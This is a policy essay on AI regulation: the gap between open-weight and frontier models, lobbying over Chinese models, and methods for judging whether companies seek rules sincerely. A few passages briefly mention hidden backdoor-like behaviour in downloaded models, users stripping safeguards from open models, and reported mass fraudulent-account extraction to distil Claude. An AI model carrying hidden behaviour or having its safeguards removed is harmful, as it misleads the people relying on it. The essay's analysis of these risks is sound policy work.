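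In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that same month, and by one measure it was only 71 days behind the closed models. Open models were therefore already close to the frontier, and the stronger reason to revisit the agency's conclusion is that models this close to the frontier can now do much more damage.

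### How far behind the open models are

The 71-day figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Closed-model developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead could be longer.

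The lead also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate index from Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On either estimate, a rule that restricts only closed models would delay general access to a dangerous capability by less than a year.

### Free models and what closed developers can charge

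An open model limits the price of a closed one, because customers can switch. If v is what a model is worth to a customer and p is its price, the most the customer will pay for the closed model is

p(closed) = p(open) + v(closed) − v(open)

Suppose a closed model does $100 worth of work for a business, while an open model does $92 worth and costs $2 to run. The business will pay no more than $10 for the closed model. If the open model could do only $60 worth, the closed developer could charge up to $42. If the government banned the open model, only competition from other closed developers would keep the price below $100.

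Closed developers therefore have a strong commercial interest in restricting open models, or at least in staying well ahead of them. Mozilla reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a capability index and cost 60 percent as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

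Mozilla also found that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights. Yet closed developers had earned 96 percent of the revenue from models there in mid-2025. The figures cover different periods and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that customers use open models for low-cost, high-volume work and still pay for the best closed ones. Few customers can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. But customers can rent these models from cloud companies, and competition between those companies keeps prices down.

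### Whether the endorsed bills restrict open weights

The state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported do not forbid publishing model weights. Meta could comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 and still give its models away.

In his September call for national rules, Lehane endorsed two California bills besides the ones on auditors. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen for biological threats. SB 1119 would require age checks and parental controls for companion chatbots. Those duties would presumably fall on the chatbot's operator, which could be a business using an open model.

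Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue developers that did not comply, while OpenAI first backed a milder version. OpenAI later said it supported independent audits in Massachusetts too. Testing a model and publishing the results does not prevent anyone from releasing it.

Anthropic's federal proposals could in effect restrict open-weight models, because they would let a government agency or a judge block a model. Two models might be equally able to explain how to make a dangerous virus, and both might refuse. If the tester checks only whether they refuse, both pass. If the tester accounts for users removing the safeguards, only the closed model passes. The second test would reflect a real difference in danger, but it would also amount to a ban on open weights above a certain level of capability.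 Amodei thinks tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he thinks new training methods may make them safer.

Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier", and argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than capability. The exemption therefore depends on how capable a model is and who built it, not on whether its weights are open. He did not say how close to the frontier a model must be for the rules to apply, which matters a great deal because the best open model is three months behind.

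The Trump administration went further and told developers on 4 August that its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption favours open developers, including Chinese ones, over the closed American companies that submit to tests. It is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a closed developer can still correct a mistake after release.

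### DeepSeek and the location of the data

OpenAI took a much harder line on Chinese models in March 2025, in the same submission that asked the White House to preempt state laws. Lehane (2025) signed the submission two months after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model alarmed American investors. Internet Governance Project (2025) quotes the submission's description of DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and calls the proposal protectionist. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI wanted allied countries to ban Chinese-made equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, including the theft of intellectual property.

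OpenAI's evidence was that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data. This is a good reason to keep sensitive data off DeepSeek's app and servers, but it doesn't apply to a copy that an American company runs on its own computers. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear which of the two OpenAI meant. OpenAI also claimed that the Chinese government could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. A downloaded model could carry hidden behaviour of this kind, and ordinary tests might miss it, but that possibility doesn't show that R1 contained any.

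The commercial benefit to OpenAI is easier to see, because DeepSeek was offering a competing model for free. A ban on the hosted service alone would have dealt with the privacy risk. Extending the ban to downloaded models would have helped OpenAI's sales much more, while adding little privacy protection.

### The copying accusations and chip controls

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of copying its models through distillation. In a letter to two senators, it claimed that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, few enough to resemble an ordinary customer's use. Anthropic had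 made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February.

The figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them without its records. The House report gives the general charge some support, saying federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a former research head at a Chinese AI company who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and described distillation as common practice. Distillation is common, but developers do not usually need fake accounts to distil models they have permission to use. Anthropic's own position is awkward, because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence,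 which it defends as fair use.

Copying harms Anthropic commercially even if it endangers no one, because it helps a cheaper rival catch up. The security concern is that the copy may have weaker safeguards and that China's government may use it. Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers responsible, help American developers share information about such attacks and close loopholes in chip controls. Penalties for fraud would not affect honest open-weight developers, but open-model advocates told Axios that a broad rule against distillation could restrict even those that built their models independently. Anthropic can also protect itself without a new law. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, it restricted users' ability to edit conversation history in October, which makes it harder to extract the model's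 reasoning.

Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States. His argument does not depend on whether Chinese models have open weights, because the model he fears most might be one that China trains in secret for its army. Chip controls also raise the costs of Anthropic's Chinese rivals, in Salop and Scheffman's sense, and may leave more chips for American developers to buy. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it loses the sales that the controls block.

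Evidence on whether the controls work is mixed. By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open models were 130 days behind when DeepSeek released R1 and 64 days behind when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the government's testers had reported in May that the gap was widening, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Chinese developers might be closer still without the controls, which smuggling may have weakened. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced chips.

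### The China FIREWALL Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill went to the House oversight committee. Private businesses could still use the models, so the bill is much narrower than what OpenAI asked for in 2025.

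The security case for restricting Chinese models is strongest in government, because government computers hold valuable secrets and officials can pay more to avoid a small risk of hidden behaviour. American developers would still gain, since every agency that drops a Chinese model is a potential customer. Companies that sell software to the government would have to find out which models their products are built on. Anysphere, for example, built its main coding model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

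The House report recommends extending the ban to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also says the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Until that changes, some businesses covered by the wider ban would have to buy closed American models. The committees consulted frontier developers, who would profit from this, but the report also recommends building American open models, which would compete with theirs.

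The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose this. Disclosure would cost very little, and customers could decide whether they cared. But a label that gives only a model's nationality would not show whether the company runs the model on its own computers or sends customers' data to China.

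## How a regulator can assess motives and guard against capture

A regulator can read a developer's proposals but rarely learns the motives behind them. Researchers have begun to study how AI companies influence policy and what evidence the companies give officials. Researchers know much less about how far this influence changes the rules.

### Interviews about influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

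| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts and publicising others | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
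| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Information overload, the danger Wagner described in pollution rulemaking, came up only once. That may be because American agencies had hardly begun to write binding AI rules, so companies had few rulemaking processes to flood with information.

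Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers did not yet have successful products to protect. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic alone earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run, which is still a good argument. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend as much. SB 53 later gave Anthropic this kind of advantage over less careful large developers.

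Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Their answers are weak evidence either way. The ranking shows how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they asked only about harmful influence. They excluded company employees, which avoided self-serving answers but also left out the people who know what the companies requested in private. The interviews also took place before California's legislature voted on SB 1047 and before any of the audit laws.

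### Safety work as a way to influence the law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use safety techniques to influence regulation. It borrows law professor Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and trying to change it. A company might avoid privacy rules, for example, by encrypting or scattering data so that the rules no longer seem to apply. Yew and Judge treat safety evaluations as a way to change the law, because evaluations can make the industry look like the natural technical authority and encourage governments to accept voluntary commitments. They also put open models in this category, which companies have used to seek exemptions.

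OpenAI's advice to the US government in 2023 and Amodei's comments on SB 1047 in 2024 both described the science of evaluating AI as "nascent". OpenAI wanted the government to help the science mature, and Amodei thought its immaturity was a reason not to write detailed rules too early.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to make AI safer, and their argument cannot show why a company uses them. A sincere company and a cynical one might run the same tests and give the same warning that the science is immature. That warning was true in 2023, but it should stop being a valid excuse as the science improves. When a company wants to wait, a regulator can ask what evidence would be enough and then check whether the company keeps to its answer. Amodei did change his position in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview.

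Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) focuses more on the risks of safety rules themselves. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, and powerful organisations could use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf also criticises several proposed remedies. The paper argues that capture could happen but does not measure how much has already occurred.

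### What companies put in writing

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments from 40 federal AI dockets, the files in which agencies gather responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing short comments, duplicates and attachments, they had 2,664. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

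Companies do not appear to have been overwhelming officials with technical literature. Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

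Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. About half of their comments did so at least once. Just 38 organisations, 5 percent of the total, produced 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

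These results are evidence against a simple version of information capture, but they leave much unsettled. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. A company can also describe its own test results without citing anything. The trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so officials should read a company's comment together with its association's.

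Tran and colleagues also could not tell whether the comments changed any rules. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no related change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect themselves in court.

### The standard of proof

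Carpenter and Moss's definition requires anyone who alleges capture to defend a view of the public interest and show that the industry deliberately moved policy away from it. Agreeing on the public interest is difficult in AI policy. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts disagreed about the rest, which included innovation, fairness and legal certainty. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition of capture, which requires industry influence and a bad outcome but not intent.

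New York's RAISE Act shows how much evidence is needed to meet the full standard. If the public interest required the ban on dangerous releases that legislators removed, then policy moved in the industry's direction, but it would still be hard to show that the companies caused the change. Governor Hochul had her own objections to the bill, and an accuser would need to know whether she held them before she heard from the companies. Dated letters and draft amendments could settle this, unlike a list of the companies' donations.

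Evidence that companies have a lot of influence is therefore not enough to prove capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law. Its map of industry interference may help to show how companies shaped policy, but a finding of capture also requires an account of what good policy would have been.

To decide how far to trust a company, a regulator only needs to know which explanation of the company's behaviour is more likely, and five tests can help.

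### Five tests of a company's motives

A regulator can test a company's motives most directly by comparing what the company says in public with what its lobbyists request in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In a 2022 paper to the European Commission, for example, OpenAI privately lobbied for lighter duties. A regulator could ask a company for everything it has sent to other governments on the same subject. The request should also cover the company's trade associations, because a company can praise a bill while paying an association to fight it. A discrepancy does not prove bad faith, since a company can support a law and object to one clause. As with SB 1047, it matters more whether the requested changes would burden competitors.

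The second test is to work out who would pay to comply with the proposal and who would be shut out of the market. A developer may prefer rules that fall on its customers, which can be bad for safety as well as unfair. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second company can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all, possibly because the developer does less when it expects its customer to do more. The model has not been tested against real AI laws, but it gives regulators a reason to be wary when a developer wants all the duties to fall on companies further down the supply chain.

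Small companies deserve the same scrutiny, because an exemption can serve a private interest just as a barrier to entry can. Two experts told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

A third test is whether the company accepts duties that would hurt it more than its rivals. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that employers can learn something about applicants from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn one. By the same reasoning, a large political donation is weak evidence of sincerity if a cynical company could afford it as easily as a sincere one. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is better evidence, because a developer of closed models that cared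 only about profit would have wanted the ban. But it was only a statement, and it did Anthropic little harm if Congress was unlikely to pass such a ban anyway.

The fourth test is whether the company acts before anyone compels it to. Anthropic passes with its 14-day wait and its six-week training delay, but the wait is a small burden and the company can abandon either policy. Companies can also act voluntarily to head off regulation. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A regulator can therefore ask whether the company would support a law that required the same practice just as strictly, with penalties. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026 when it asked California to require monitoring during training.

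The last test is whether people without a stake support the rule, but such people are hard to find. The R Street Institute describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in Yandle's theory, whose moral case helps companies with commercial motives. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking at a conference with a small group of critics of corporate influence, a large share of whom had been affiliated with Google DeepMind at some point. Past affiliation does not make their views worthless, but a regulator should give more weight to supporters who have criticised the company before or who would lose money if the rule passed.

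### How much a signal should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this evidence. The odds that a company is sincere, after the regulator has seen it do something, are

new odds = old odds × (chance a sincere company would do it ÷ chance a cynical one would)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a company is sincere, and the company then endorses a popular, inexpensive disclosure law. A sincere company would do this with probability 0.8 and a cynical one with probability 0.7. The ratio is 1.14, so the chance that the company is sincere rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

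Now suppose the company backs a rule that would delay its own best model and leave its rivals alone. If a sincere company would do this half the time and a cynical one only a tenth of the time, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the chance that the company is sincere rises from 50 percent to 83 percent. A more suspicious regulator who started at 20 percent would end at 56 percent.

A regulator can use the same figures to interpret a company's refusal. Half of sincere companies would also decline to back the costly rule, so a refusal lowers the chance that a company is sincere only from 50 to 36 percent. Refusing to back the cheap law lowers it from 50 to 40 percent. In this example, a regulator learns more from a company's refusal to back the cheap law than from its support for that law.

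However, a "cynical" company may have either of two opposite aims, weak rules or rules that exclude its rivals. The next set of invented figures separates these aims.

| Chance that the company supports | If sincere | If it wants weak rules | If it wants to exclude rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict duty that also binds it | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| An exemption for small companies | 70% | 80% | 20% |

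If the three motives seem equally likely at first, the probability that a company wants weak rules falls to 5 percent once it supports the strict duty. Sincerity, at 53 percent, is still only somewhat more likely than a wish to exclude rivals, at 42 percent. If the company also supports the exemption, the probability of sincerity rises to 74 percent and that of exclusion falls to 17 percent. From support for the exemption alone, the regulator would have learned little about whether the company wanted weak rules. A regulator therefore needs to know a company's position on both the strictness of a rule and its scope.

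The calculation can mislead in several ways. Multiplying the two rows assumes that the decisions are independent once the motive is known, but five endorsements drafted by the same lobbyist are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. People also tend to choose probabilities that confirm what they already think, though they can reduce this bias by writing the figures down before the company takes a position. Finally, a company that knows the tests can try to pass them, so an action is informative only while it would be expensive to fake.

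### The tests applied to the eight cases

| Case | Public words and conduct | Who pays, who is shut out | Accepts duties that hurt it more than rivals? | Acted first? | Support from people without a stake | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal | Conflict: lighter rules sought in Brussels, prior approval rejected in 2025 | Frontier developers pay; delay could stop a new one | No clear sign; existing models needed no licence | Partly, through voluntary commitments | Limited; Marcus agreed but had founded AI companies | Why OpenAI changed its position |
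| Registration and the RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Act; OpenAI's president funded a campaign against its sponsor | Large developers pay; almost nobody is shut out | No; the duty is cheap | No evidence | Unclear; one author of the registry proposal had advised OpenAI | What companies asked the governor to change |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047; Anthropic sought amendments and later endorsed SB 53 | Mostly large developers | No; SB 53 cost Anthropic less than careless rivals | Yes, with published safety frameworks | Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 | Private talks with legislators and the governor |
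| Audit laws | OpenAI and Anthropic backed binding audits in Illinois | Large developers pay; latecomers may lack auditors | No clear sign | Partly; Anthropic let METR review its reports | Sponsors from both parties for the federal bill | Audit prices; who asked for weaker clauses |
| Embedded evaluators | Access promised, then control over publication sought | The developer or donors pay; nobody is shut out | Anthropic accepts unwelcome findings that rivals may avoid | Yes, but it can withdraw | Over 100 researchers, on conditions Accenture appears to fail | Contracts, fees and redacted findings |
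| Testing before release | Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its framework | Mid-sized companies may pay; waiting hurts entrants | Unclear | Partly; Anthropic restricted Mythos | Bengio, with reservations, for Hassabis's plan | The draft's full definition of who is covered |
| Anthropic's call to slow down | The November essay asks for more than the October draft | The leaders first, others if the law defines the frontier broadly | Yes for a long wait, barely for 14 days | Yes, on a small scale | Divided; some want a complete halt | Whether Anthropic would back a bill that matched the essay |
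| Open-weight and Chinese models | OpenAI warned officials about open models, then signed a letter defending them | Open developers and their users | Anthropic rejected a ban that would help it; OpenAI had sought one | Little to judge | Government testers confirm some of the risk, not the case for a ban | What OpenAI told policymakers in private |

In five of the eight cases, at least some of the missing evidence is about what companies said or agreed to in private. This most limits the first test, which should be the most revealing. In the licensing and testing cases, a company asked for less when it dealt with a legal text than it had in public. Illinois is an exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported audits that would bind them.

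The cases differ more in who would be shut out. Registration threatens almost no competitor, while a licence or a compulsory 30-day review could seriously harm a start-up that was running out of money. Whether a company benefits from its own position also varies by subject. Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage when it opposed the ban on Chinese models, but it gained one from SB 53. A regulator should therefore apply the tests to each request separately instead of deciding once that a company is trustworthy.

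### Safeguards that do not depend on motive

A regulator will often still be unsure of a company's motives after these tests, and a sincere company may later get new leaders or run short of money. So it helps to design rules that would work even if the company's motives were bad.

Safeguards have costs too. The earlier hypothetical rule had benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and capture by the industry would cut its net benefit from 60 to 30. Suppose safeguards that cost 5 would halve that loss. The net benefit would then be 40 with capture and 55 without it, so the safeguards are worth having if the chance of capture is more than one in three. If they cost only 2, a chance of about 13 percent is enough, so it makes sense to adopt low-cost safeguards even for companies that seem honest.

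Exempting small companies is the simplest way to prevent a rule from keeping out competitors, but a small company may build something dangerous. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* lists three possible triggers for regulation: what a model cost to develop, how well it performs on tests such as finding software flaws, and how many commercial users it has. A cost trigger could miss a cheap but capable model. Legislators could exempt small companies from routine paperwork but still require them to report dangerous test results. That would reduce the risk created by the exemption, though some small companies would have to pay for tests.

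Thresholds also need regular review, because cheaper computing brings more companies over a fixed threshold and better methods let dangerous models stay under it. But every review gives companies another chance to lobby. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that it covered fewer models. Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan a training run. A review every two years, with published reasons and data, would reduce both problems.

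Governments that employ their own experts rely less on the industry's account of the facts. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* complains that companies such as Scale AI, which has business interests in AI evaluation, helped the American and British safety institutes set standards for testing. The complaint is reasonable, though AI Now campaigns against the power of large technology companies. At the $400,000 per specialist assumed earlier, a staff of 50 would cost $20 million a year. The government would also have to stop companies from hiring these specialists away, or accept that some would hope for a job in the industry. Bans on taking such jobs help but make recruitment harder. Expertise also does not always lead to stricter rules. The former congressional staffer thought more technical staff made lawmakers less likely to choose the most extreme regulation,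 which could mean better rules or weaker ones.

Disclosing companies' contacts with officials would supply much of the evidence missing from the table. Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone could restrain the industry, and one thought that publishing a list of meetings between lobbyists and officials would help only slightly. Publishing the wording that companies propose, with the date and the submitter's name, would be more useful, because a list of meetings does not show what anybody asked for. This would take officials' time, and companies might become less candid or make their requests in unrecorded conversations instead. Officials would also need to exempt details of security flaws, and companies could abuse that exemption to hide ordinary lobbying.

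Companies can afford to send someone to every meeting, while most of the public cannot. A government can pay an advocate to represent the public, as many American states do when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Five specialists would cost $2 million a year at the same assumed salary, and they would need access to some confidential test results. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a law may matter most, so an advocate who joins only when formal comments open could be too late. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow policy down. The advocate would also have to choose among many ideas of the public interest, and a hostile administration could appoint someone who did very little.

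An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that could otherwise protect incumbents for decades, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules did. Dickinson describes a related problem in which burdensome procedures stop agencies from updating their rules. He therefore prefers courts and general law, but the problem is also a reason to let rules expire unless legislators renew them. Expiry dates are risky if the industry wants weak rules, because it only has to block the renewal. A compulsory review after five years, with the rule staying in force unless legislators repeal it, avoids that danger but gives them less reason to act. The choice depends on which kind of capture seems more likely. An expiry date suits a licence, which can keep competitors out, better than a duty to report accidents.

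Competition officials could also review a rule before it takes effect, estimate how many companies it would deter and suggest less restrictive wording. After two or three years, they could check whether fewer companies had entered the market, as economists did after the GDPR. The first review would delay the rule, perhaps by a few months, and prolong the danger it addresses. Competition officials know little about AI safety and may have political loyalties or settled views. They should have to publish their advice, and the safety regulator should be free to reject that advice as long as it explains why.
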